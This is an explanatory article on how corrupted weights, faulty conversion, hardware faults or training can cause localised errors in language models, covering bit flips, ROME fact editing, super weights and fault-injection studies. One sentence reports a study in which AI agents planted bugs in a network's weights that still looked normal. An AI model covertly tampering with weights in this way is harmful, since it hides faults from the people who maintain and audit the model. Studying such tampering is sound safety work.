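# Can Corrupted or Wrongly Processed Weights Cause Localised Errors in Neural Networks?

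## What lies between stored weights and an output?

A neural network computes its output from stored numbers called weights (or parameters). Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit the training data, and after that they normally stay fixed. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Between training and use, the weights pass through files, conversion programs, memory and processors, and a fault at any of these points can change what the model writes. Sometimes the text becomes nonsense. In other cases the error is localised, meaning that it affects only certain words, subjects, languages or moments, and its cause is much harder to find.

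A model might write fluently but fail on one word, or do every sum correctly except those with a carry in one place. A damaged weight is an obvious possible cause. In 2026, users of the M2 language models from the Chinese company MiniMax found that the models could not say the name of a pop singer, Ma Jiaqi, although they could give his band and the date of his debut. MiniMax reproduced the failure and explained it in *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?* (2026). The explanation depends on which weights a single word uses.

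### One token through the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. A program called the tokenizer splits text into these tokens. In M2's vocabulary, "Ma" is token 4143, and the two Chinese characters of "Jiaqi" form a single token, 190467. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the models' technical report, gives the vocabulary size as 200,064 tokens.

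The first weights to act on a token are its embedding, one row of a large table. In M2, each row has 3,072 numbers, which represent the token inside the network. The table holds about 615 million weights, but the model looks up only row 190467 for the token "Jiaqi".

The resulting vector then passes through 62 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum, the "residual stream", in which each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back in. Whatever a layer adds, including an error, stays there unless a later layer removes it.

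Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In M2, it is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 256 small feed-forward networks, a router scores them for each token, and only eight run. Processing a token uses 9.8 billion of the model's 229.9 billion weights.

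Before these parts, most current models apply normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Normalisation can pull an abnormal value back into range, but it shrinks the other values too. Suppose one entry of a 3,072-entry vector becomes a million times larger than the rest. Dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size reduces that entry to about 55 and all the others to almost zero, so most of the information at that position is lost.

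After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector, *h*, by an output matrix that again has one row per token. The product with row *k* is the logit of token *k*, its score as the next token:

z_k = h · u_k

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), and sampling then picks a token. A common rule, top-p sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a threshold such as 0.95. This makes a gradual change in probability look absolute, because a token with 3 per cent of the probability will never appear if another token has 97 per cent.

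The model takes the chosen token as input and repeats the process. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides this work into a "prefill" stage, which processes the whole prompt, and a "decode" loop, which adds one token at a time. Between steps, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. An error can therefore reach later steps through the cache or through a wrong token used as input.

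The fault with the singer's name was in the output weights. MiniMax compared the weights before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The input row for "Jiaqi" had hardly changed, while its output row was among the most changed in the vocabulary. Fewer than five post-training examples contained the token. So the model could still process the name in a prompt but could no longer produce it. No stored number was corrupt, but a disk error in the output row's 3,072 numbers could have given users much the same symptom, so the symptom alone is weak evidence of the cause.

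### From training to the chip

Errors can enter the weights at any stage, beginning with training. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) notes that training systems typically do much of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keep a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights. Each training step computes gradients, which set the direction and size of the next adjustment to the weights. If a chip returns a wrong gradient without any error signal, the optimiser applies it like any other. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption, and *TrainSDC* (2026) deals with it in training runs. The checkpoint, the file or files holding the finished weights, then preserves the damage.

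Before a checkpoint is used, conversion programs usually rename, reorder and merge its matrices, or quantise them (store each weight in fewer bits). Elhage and colleagues point out that the learned part of a normalisation step can be folded into the matrix next to it. If a converter did this and the loader then applied the normalisation weights again, the same values would be scaled twice. Row order also matters. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that took over selected weights from its predecessor, and names an identical vocabulary as a precondition for transferring the embedding and output rows. Row 5,000 represents the same token in both models only if they number their tokens the same way. If part of a table slipped by one row, each affected token would have its neighbour's meaning, even though every number in the table was intact.

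Next, serving software loads the weights into its own reconstruction of the network. In the serving program vLLM, the *minimax m2* module rebuilds M2's attention using settings for position encoding, a small constant in the normalisation formula, and quantisation. A wrong value for any of these changes the output even when the checkpoint is correct.

The weights now sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where heat, wear or radiation can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Error-correcting memory guards against this with extra check bits. The usual scheme repairs any single flipped bit in a block and detects, but cannot repair, any two. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) therefore inject two flips at a time when they simulate memory faults in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. This is a sensible test, but perhaps a poor guide to what happens in practice,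 since a detected double error tends to stop the program. Ko and colleagues cite 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during Meta's 54-day training run of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Damage goes unnoticed only if more bits flip together than the code can detect, or if the flips occur in a part of the chip without full protection. Both are possible. For example, one defective driver circuit in current GPU memory can corrupt 32 bits at once.

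The last step is the arithmetic, which can go wrong even when the weights are correct. A processor can return a wrong product, or a compiler can introduce a fault when it translates the program.

### What one flipped bit does to the weight 0.5

How bad a flip is depends on the number format. Language models commonly use bf16, which has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven fraction bits *m*. An ordinary bf16 number has the value

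x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. For 0.5 the sign bit is 0, the exponent is 126 (binary 01111110) and the fraction bits are all 0, which gives 2^−1 × 1.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
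| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1, and the other takes it close to the largest number the format can hold. Flipping exponent bit *p*, counted from zero, multiplies the value by 2^(2^p) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The top bit therefore changes the value by a factor of 2^128. *TrainSDC* shows that small gradients are so exposed because their exponents are low, which means their high exponent bits are mostly 0 and flipping a 0 enlarges the value. The same holds for weights, since any weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so even its worst flip keeps the value within a narrow range.

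The output feels the change only through multiplication. If a weight changes by ΔW and the activation that it multiplies (the intermediate value that the network has computed for this input) is *x*, the result changes by

Δy = x · ΔW

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives an example of how much *x* can vary. In OPT-125M, a small language model, one activation channel reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same damage to a weight therefore causes an error at least thirty times as large through that channel as through most of its neighbours. For the lowest fraction-bit flip in the table, the error is about 0.02 in the first case and under 0.001 in the second.

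When a weight's highest exponent bit flips, almost any activation produces an enormous error. An error this large can stay local only if most inputs never use the weight. This is true of weights in an input embedding row, which the model doesn't read when the prompt lacks that row's token, but not of weights in an output row, because the model computes every token's logit at every step. Depending on the sign of the activation, a huge value in an output row would either lower its token's score so far that the model never writes that token or raise it so far that the model writes nothing else.

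### Four causes

A localised error can come from corrupted stored weights, incorrect weight processing, an execution fault or learned behaviour. Corruption is an unintended change to a stored value, such as the flip above. Incorrect processing is a deliberate transformation done incorrectly, such as the table shifted by one row. In an execution fault, the weights are correct but the chip, compiler or serving software calculates with them incorrectly. An error is learned behaviour if it occurs when the weights are as training left them and the arithmetic is correct, as with the missing name in M2.

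Execution faults are not always easy to distinguish from faults in the weights. A wrong position setting in the serving software is an execution fault because it leaves the weights intact, while a loader that splits a matrix in the wrong place has processed the weights incorrectly. The two may look alike to a user. A chip error during training is harder to classify because it starts as an execution fault but leaves a wrong value in the checkpoint, which is then present in every later copy.

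### Four kinds of "local"

People who call an error localised can mean quite different things, and the differences are useful evidence about the cause.

An error may follow the input or token, as with "Jiaqi". Rarely used rows and unusually large activations both make this possible.

An error may be concentrated in one ability or language, but the link to particular weights is looser in these cases. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes what individual experts respond to in the model OLMoE-1B-7B. One expert in an early layer responds to scientific and mathematical terms, symbols and units, but many others respond to fragments of names and technical words. Losing one of those would affect a type of token more than a subject such as mathematics. Experts are also used often. If M2's router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process one token in 32, and about 96 per cent of hundred-token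 texts would use it at least once. Languages are better candidates for localised errors, because each has many tokens of its own. MiniMax found that post-training had noticeably changed the direction of the output rows for 29.7 per cent of Japanese tokens, against 3.5 per cent of tokens in English and other Latin-script languages. Training caused that change, but a conversion error in the same rows would also affect Japanese more than Latin-script languages.

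Some errors affect only certain positions in the text or certain processing steps. Sun and colleagues traced two injected faults through a model. A corrupted weight altered one entry of the vector at every position, and the next layer spread the error to every entry. A single wrong calculation altered only one position, and the following normalisation masked the error. A corrupted weight also remains corrupted at every later step, while a temporary computation fault affects only one step unless it changes a token or the cache.

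Finally, an error may occur only on one type of machine or in one configuration. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a report on Apple's developer forum by the makers of an audio program, describes a model that fails on M1 computers after a system update but works on M2 and later chips with the same program, model file and inputs. *M3 not bit-reproducible under prefix-cache reuse (cache vs recompute)*, a user's report on MiniMax's newer M3 model, links differences in output to how much of the prompt the software reads from the cache instead of recomputing. The log-probabilities changed by up to about 1.8, a sixfold change in probability.

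From the mechanisms above, one would expect roughly the following pattern.

| Cause | Input or token | Ability or language | Time or position | Machine or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted stored weight | Yes, if few inputs use the weight | Only if the weight mainly serves that ability | Constant until someone reloads a clean copy | One machine if the damage is in memory, every user of the file if it is on disk |
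| Incorrect weight processing | Yes, if it misplaces certain rows | Yes, if it hits many tokens of one language | Constant over time | Every machine with the converted version, none with the original |
| Execution fault | Seldom, unless a bug depends on particular values or lengths | Seldom | Often, and it may last a single step | Often: one chip, software version or cache setting |
| Learned behaviour | Yes | Yes | Constant over time | None: it appears wherever sound copies run correctly |

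Random sampling makes it harder to tell a constant fault from an intermittent one. If a faulty weight lowers the correct token's probability from 90 to 60 per cent, it does so on every run, but the user sees errors only on some runs and may well blame the hardware.

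## Can a small change to the weights damage one behaviour alone?

If one weight W_ij changes by δ, output i of its layer changes by δ · x_j, where x_j is the activation that the weight multiplies. A small change can therefore damage one behaviour alone if x_j is large when the model performs that behaviour and close to zero otherwise. Whether x_j follows this pattern depends mostly on the weight's position in the network.

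### Four places for the same fault

An embedding row is the simplest case. Looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else, so x_j is exactly zero for all other tokens. Once the damaged token appears, attention can carry its wrong vector to later positions, which may cause errors in the rest of the text.

Even a moderate error in an output row can do broad harm if it raises the token's logit, because the model uses every output row at every step. An error that lowers the logit does narrower harm, mainly where the token belongs. Suppose the damage lowers the logit by 5. Where the token should have had a probability of 90 per cent, it now has about 6 per cent. Where it should have had 0.1 per cent, the probability of each other token rises by only about a thousandth of its value, which nobody would notice. If the damage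 raises the logit by 5 instead, that 0.1 per cent becomes 13 per cent, and the token starts to appear in unrelated text.

Image classifiers end in a similar matrix, with one row of weights per class. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) gives the general rule for changing several weights in the same row. Adding a vector *d* to a class's row changes that class's score by *d* · *f*, where *f* holds the image's features, so the score stays the same for any image whose features are at right angles to *d*. One of the paper's edits moves a visual concept from one class to another by changing only 16 weights, eight in each class's row.

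An expert's weights act only on the tokens the router sends to it, which in MiniMax's M2 is one in 32 on average. The model's weight counts imply that roughly 99 per cent of its weights belong to experts, so almost any random fault in M2 would leave most tokens unaffected but affect some tokens in most long texts. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to the whole model's computation, and damage to one of those would presumably spread well beyond the tokens it processes.

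Damage to a dense middle layer is the least likely to stay confined to one behaviour, because every token passes through the whole layer. The attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix multiply the normalised vector from the residual stream, which has few entries near zero. The second feed-forward matrix is a partial exception. Its input has passed through a nonlinear function that can push many entries close to zero, so some of its columns matter to only a few inputs.

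### Changing one fact on purpose

A deliberate edit can have a narrow effect, even in a dense middle layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one weight matrix.

To choose the matrix, they ran the language model GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the embeddings of each subject, such as "Space Needle". This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring only the vector at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

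ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix W as a memory. Its input is a key *k*, which represents the subject, and its output is a value *v* = W*k*, which encodes the information the model has stored about that subject. The edit should make a chosen key *k*∗ produce a new value *v*∗ while changing the values for all other keys as little as possible.

Let the columns of K be keys from a large sample of text, and the columns of V their values. The task is to minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗. Write C for KKᵀ, and assume that the trained matrix is already the best fit without the constraint, so that WC = VKᵀ. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

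W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes Λ, and the result is

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

To check it, multiply both sides by k∗. The product (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ cancels the denominator, which leaves Wk∗ + v∗ − Wk∗ = v∗. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

(v∗ − Wk∗) · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

As in the δ · x_j rule, the change adds the same error vector to every key's value, scaled by the key's overlap with k∗, so a key with no overlap keeps its old value.

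A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and let the sample contain the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the edit should make k∗ = (1, 1) produce v∗ = (1, 3). Then v∗ − Wk∗ is (0, 2), C⁻¹k∗ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The edit therefore adds nothing to the first row of W and adds (0.4, 1.6) to the second, so W′ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

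| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common in the sample | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) |
| (0, 1), rare in the sample | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) |
| (4, −1), no weighted overlap | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |

C moves the damage from common keys to rare ones, whereas with plain overlap the common key and the rare key would each have been off by 1.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 by 6,400 entries, about ten million in total, and an edit changes nearly all of them. The effect is narrow because these changes are coordinated. The number of weights that change is a poor predictor of how many behaviours change.

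### How narrow the edits turned out to be

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing in false statements, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After each edit, they tested the model on other subjects for which the original answer was true. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 78.1 per cent of these cases before editing and 75.4 per cent after a ROME edit. For the larger GPT-J, the figure fell from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same facts reduced it to 40.4 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 10.3 per cent for GPT-J. These are good results for ROME, but fifteen volunteers who read the models' texts found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a more constrained kind of fine-tuning. The automatic scores had not shown this loss.

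Later work confirms that most single edits do little general harm, though some are disastrous. Harm is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to place Sri Lanka south of Australia, and its perplexity barely changed. When they edited it to put China in Antarctica, perplexity rose fiftyfold. "China" was a single token at the start of the prompt, which is known to be risky with this method. The denominator k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ and the size of the edit were both outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand.

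The wider damage from an edit also depends on the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, but LLaMA-3.2's only from 9.46 to 9.59. They also found that setting one fixed tenth of the edited layer's weights to zero made GPT-2 XL prefer the original answer again for 82 per cent of edits that had not been used to choose those weights. The edits had suppressed the facts without erasing them. A model that cannot state a fact may therefore still contain it, as was true of M2 and the singer's name.

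Perplexity can miss other kinds of damage. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B and compared its free text with the original model's. Its answers to yes-or-no questions about its values and personality showed almost no change. In longer answers, however, the edited model drifted towards politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, which nothing in the edits suggested would happen. The differences were modest. A language model given a description of them could tell the two models' texts apart with a score of 0.63 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

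*Moir* (2026) points to a similar gap in how researchers usually test edits. They check unrelated facts from the same collection as the edited ones, which cannot reveal a collapse in mathematics or programming.

The damage can also grow with the number of edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two published methods took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to near-zero accuracy on three language tests after only 100 successive edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found substantial losses in mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference when thousands of facts were changed together using MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, or the newer AlphaEdit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits AlphaEdit with largely reducing side effects, but *FisherEdit* (2026) finds that AlphaEdit noticeably lowers scores on programming and science questions. *FisherEdit*, *ManiEdit* and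 *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* each promote their own method, so their rankings deserve some caution. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, MEMIT edits left the average score on six general tests within 0.5 points of the original for one model and within 1.8 for another.

The single edits are the most relevant to the question of localised errors. They show that changing one matrix can alter one fact and leave nearly everything else working, although how much appears to still work depends on what the tests cover.

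### One weight that ruins the whole model

The clearest counter-example involves the same kind of matrix. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in the second feed-forward matrix of an early layer of Llama-7B. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

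Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. It has a large effect because the activation it multiplies, x_j, is unusually large, so their product dominates the matrix's output. This produces a huge value that stays in the residual stream through all later layers, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks this value by 75 per cent, and the model then heavily favours common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring the huge value by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

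Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo-1B, a small open model with two known super weights, zeroing both raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. When they ran 1,000 different texts through the model, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes every time, so x_j was large for these weights on every text tested.

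They then zeroed the two largest weights of this matrix type in each of five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and nothing happened. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. That seems too strong, because they picked these weights by size, while Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for activation spikes. The newer models may have super weights that this search missed. The result does show that a weight's size is a poor predictor of how much damage removing it would do. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet removing them was harmless.

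The choice of test can also hide this kind of collapse. Zeroing two super weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024 and left it hardly able to write, but its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Someone who saw just the test score might conclude that the model had lost only some knowledge of science.

An independent replication on OLMo-1B also tested a repair. Zeroing only one of the two super weights, at row 1764 and column 1710 of the matrix in layer 1, raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884.3. Asked to complete a sentence about Tokyo, the model placed the city "in the ocean" and then repeated itself. The repair froze every existing weight and added a single trainable patch vector to row 1764. After 400 short training steps on a laptop processor, with the intact model's outputs as the target, perplexity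 fell to 25.2. This undid about 93 per cent of the damage, measured by the average log-probability of the text.

The patch was nearly three times as long as the original row and pointed in a very different direction (the cosine of the angle between them was about 0.13), so it did not simply put the missing number back. Its effect was spread over many entries, and keeping only the 16 largest made the model markedly worse. This is only one repair of one small model, but it shows that a patch can restore good behaviour without revealing which weight was faulty.

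The damaged model's outputs also diverged most from the original's on a cluster of words that included lobster, crab, molluscs and the North Sea. The cluster is weak evidence that the weight had something to do with marine life, because the model could not finish a sentence about Tokyo either, and a global fault can look local when there are few examples.

### Why an arbitrary change usually spreads

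Super weights are rare, and most weights in a dense layer have far less effect. But a typical weight still isn't dedicated to a single behaviour. Networks appear to represent many more features (subjects, grammatical roles, properties of things) than they have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, so the features must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

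A network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. If a fault adds δ to a weight that reads the first coordinate, the output changes by δ when the first feature is present and by −δ/2 when either of the others is. No change to that row of weights can affect only the first feature, because the change would have to be at right angles to the other two directions, and no direction in the plane is at right angles to both. Superposition can therefore make it impossible to damage one feature alone, even on purpose.

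Overlaps between directions are smaller in a larger space, and deliberate edits can exploit that. Two random directions in 6,400 dimensions, the size of a key in GPT-2 XL, typically have a cosine of about 1/√6,400, or 1/80, so a change aligned with one key would affect it about eighty times as much as a randomly placed key of the same length. A change in a random direction affects all keys to a similar, usually slight, degree, and a larger change increases the damage to all of them.

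Real keys are not random, though. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows mathematically that how much an edit interferes with other stored facts depends on how much their representations overlap with that of the edited fact. It found this overlap in every language model it examined. Most of the overlaps were close to zero, but a few were large. An edit or a fault may therefore leave most facts intact and damage a few that have no obvious connection with it.

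How much features overlap depends partly on training. Ropinski and Kranz had language models edit image classifiers by hand, then trained new classifiers with a method that included practice edits and penalised any effect on other images. On one task, stopping the classifier from confusing two classes, GPT-6 Astra's net score rose from 0.46 on ordinary networks to 0.79 on those trained with this method. However, ordinary networks were already easy to edit in four of the nine settings, so not everything in a network is entangled.

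### Why chance seldom produces narrow damage

Narrow damage can happen in two ways. A fault may change weights that very few inputs use, such as those in an embedding row. Or many weights may change together, in a direction that only the affected inputs share, as in a ROME edit.

Chance can practically never shift millions of weights in the right proportions to damage one behaviour alone, but people and AI systems can. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant bugs in at most 3 per cent of a network's weights, and the altered weights still looked normal. Designing such a change takes trial and error, which a stray bit flip doesn't involve.

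A random bit flip can damage a rarely used row by chance, without coordinated changes to other weights. M2's embedding and output tables hold about 1.2 billion of its 229.9 billion weights, or one weight in 190. If all the weights were in bf16, only one flip in 16 would hit the top exponent bit and be sure to do serious harm. On these figures, about one random flip in 3,000 would badly damage a single token's row. Even then, users might seldom need that token, or a flip in an output row might make the model favour the token and so disrupt all its output. This is a rough estimate, because flips that change a weight less could sometimes matter too. Experiments with random bit flips are a better guide to what happens elsewhere in the network.

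Software errors are different because programs handle weights in meaningful blocks. A converter that misplaces part of a table damages whole rows, and one that mislabels an expert damages the output for everything routed to it. Training also acts on these blocks and can leave a rare token's row poorly adjusted without any corruption. If a model fails on one word but otherwise works, a badly converted or poorly trained row is a more likely cause than a random change to a stored number.

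## What do random bit flips do to a language model's output?

Researchers study random bit flips by fault injection, which means flipping bits in a model on purpose and comparing its output with that of an undamaged run. Most flips have no visible effect. A few turn the text into nonsense, and others leave it fluent but wrong. It is harder to establish whether the wrong answers cluster in one subject or language, because few experiments keep one fault in place while testing many different prompts.

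### Thirteen million injected faults

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one per run. For a weight fault, they flipped two random bits in one stored weight. For an execution fault, they flipped one or two bits in one value the model had just calculated. They tested their three main models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, on five multiple-choice tests and several tests that required written answers, such as school mathematics and questions about a passage. Other models translated German or summarised articles.

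Across all models, tasks and fault types, scores fell by an average of 2.28 per cent of their fault-free value. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with weight faults. Multiple-choice scores fell by 1.65 per cent on average and scores for written answers by 3.2 per cent. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the right option highest, and a small disturbance usually doesn't change which option comes first. In written answers, a wrong token becomes part of the input for every token after it. In one run, a fault changed a plus to a minus in the second step of a solution, which made the final answer wrong.

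Faults still did more harm when Sun and colleagues told the models to give only the final number than when the models worked step by step. Execution faults during the reasoning hardly changed the final accuracy. The models sometimes recovered from a wrong token partway through, whereas a bare answer is followed by no further tokens that could correct it.

The results in *Rotated Robustness* suggest that an average loss of 2 per cent may come from a few faults doing enormous harm, rather than every fault doing slight harm. The experiment stored the weights of OPT-125M as 8-bit integers and flipped a random 0.03 per cent of their bits, or roughly 200,000, in each of 500 runs. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. A search through failed runs then found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own.

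### Why a bad weight spreads further than a bad calculation

Sun and colleagues found weight faults consistently more harmful than execution faults. The reason lies in how a layer processes several tokens together. Let x_tj be entry *j* of the vector at position *t* in the text. The layer's output is a table with one row per position and one column per output entry:

y_ti = Σ_j W_ij · x_tj

If the weight W_ij changes by δ, then y_ti changes by δ · x_tj at every position *t*, so the fault spoils the whole of column *i*. The next matrix, V, mixes the columns:

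z_tk = Σ_i V_ki · y_ti

Each z_tk now changes by V_ki · δ · x_tj, so the error reaches every row and every column.

Now suppose the weights are correct but one result, y_ti, is wrong by ε. After the next matrix, z_tk is wrong by V_ki · ε, but only in row *t*. Other positions can pick up the error only through attention, and normalisation can often shrink it before then. *BitFlipScope* (2025) uses the way errors spread to find a damaged block by comparing a model's internal values with those of a clean copy.

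A weight fault affects every token, but the size of the error in a column varies with x_tj, so a moderate fault can matter for some tokens and not for others.

### Nonsense and plausible mistakes

Sun and colleagues divided the wrong outputs into two groups. Distorted outputs contain repeated or meaningless tokens, which any reader would notice. Subtly wrong outputs read normally but contain false information. On the mathematics test, most wrong answers were subtly wrong in every case except Qwen2.5-7B with weight faults.

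Weight faults distorted 13.28 per cent of outputs and execution faults 0.89 to 1.21 per cent. These figures appear to be Qwen's, since execution faults distorted less than 0.1 per cent of Falcon's outputs. The 13.28 per cent is close to the 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, chance that flipping two random bits of a 16-bit weight will flip its top exponent bit. Qwen's loss of 13.09 per cent on the same test is also close to this. It seems that nearly every flip of the top exponent bit ruined the answer and that few other weight flips did. Falcon lost only 9.36 per cent, so some of its answers must have survived even that flip.

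The errors grouped by bit position support this reading. Flips in the top exponent bit were the most harmful in every case, and flips confined to the fraction bits never produced distorted text, though lower bits contributed to the subtly wrong answers. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) covers many simultaneous flips and describes a similar range of outcomes, including incoherent text, drifting meaning and output that breaks off abruptly.

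A subtly wrong answer shows only that the damage was too small to garble the text, not that the error is localised. A fault that makes a model get one sum wrong may also have made it worse at history and French.

### The number format changes the odds

The older 16-bit format, float16, has five exponent bits to bf16's eight. Flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 2^16, compared with 2^128 in bf16, and turns 0.5 into 32,768. That error is still very large, but later layers are more likely to absorb it. Sun and colleagues tested three floating-point formats and found float16 the most resilient, followed by the 32-bit format and then bf16. The 32-bit format covers the same range as bf16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit because each weight has twice as many bits.

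Weights stored as integers withstood bit flips better still. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all their accuracy under the faults that damaged the bf16 version. Quantisation stores each weight as a whole number of steps of size Δ, so flipping bit *k* changes the weight by 2^k · Δ. With eight bits, the worst flip moves the weight by 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight the format can represent.

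Huang and colleagues ranked the formats in the same order. When they flipped one bit position at a time in a float16 model, accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test was 62.79 per cent for the top exponent bit and at least 80.46 per cent for every other position. Exponent bits also matter most for faults during training, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

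### When and where the fault strikes

Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the timing of bit flips. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B on thirteen tasks in reasoning, other languages, mathematics and programming. They ran every question ten times, each time flipping one bit at a random place in either a weight or a calculated value. The flip happened while the model was reading the prompt, producing the first token of its answer, or producing a random later token.

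This table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in per cent, on a yes-or-no reading test (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Fault | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.71 | 61.22 | 42.43 |
| Calculation, reading the prompt | 82.81 | 60.39 | 40.18 |
| Calculation, first token | 79.47 | 59.97 | 38.48 |
| Calculation, later token | 83.71 | 60.47 | 41.99 |
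| Weight, reading the prompt | 82.05 | 59.29 | 38.23 |
| Weight, first token | 83.12 | 59.02 | 37.43 |
| Weight, later token | 83.71 | 60.23 | 41.85 |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so later faults can't change the score. A wrong calculation at that token lowers the score by about four points. A bad weight at the same stage lowers it by less than one, because it affects only the last token of the prompt. In programming, a bad weight does more damage than a wrong calculation, because it keeps interfering until the program is finished. The small losses from later faults in programming are partly an artefact of the test, since the experiment allowed up to 512 tokens and some faults came after a short program was already complete.

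The effect of a fault can depend on which token it hits. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the fourth to the sixty-fourth. At most of these positions, the model still solved the problem almost every time, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points. They suspect that the reasoning depends on such tokens, as it does on a number in a calculation, while a word like "the" can be wrong without consequences. To a reader, such an error would be localised in time or position, though a different random fault would probably spoil a different sentence.

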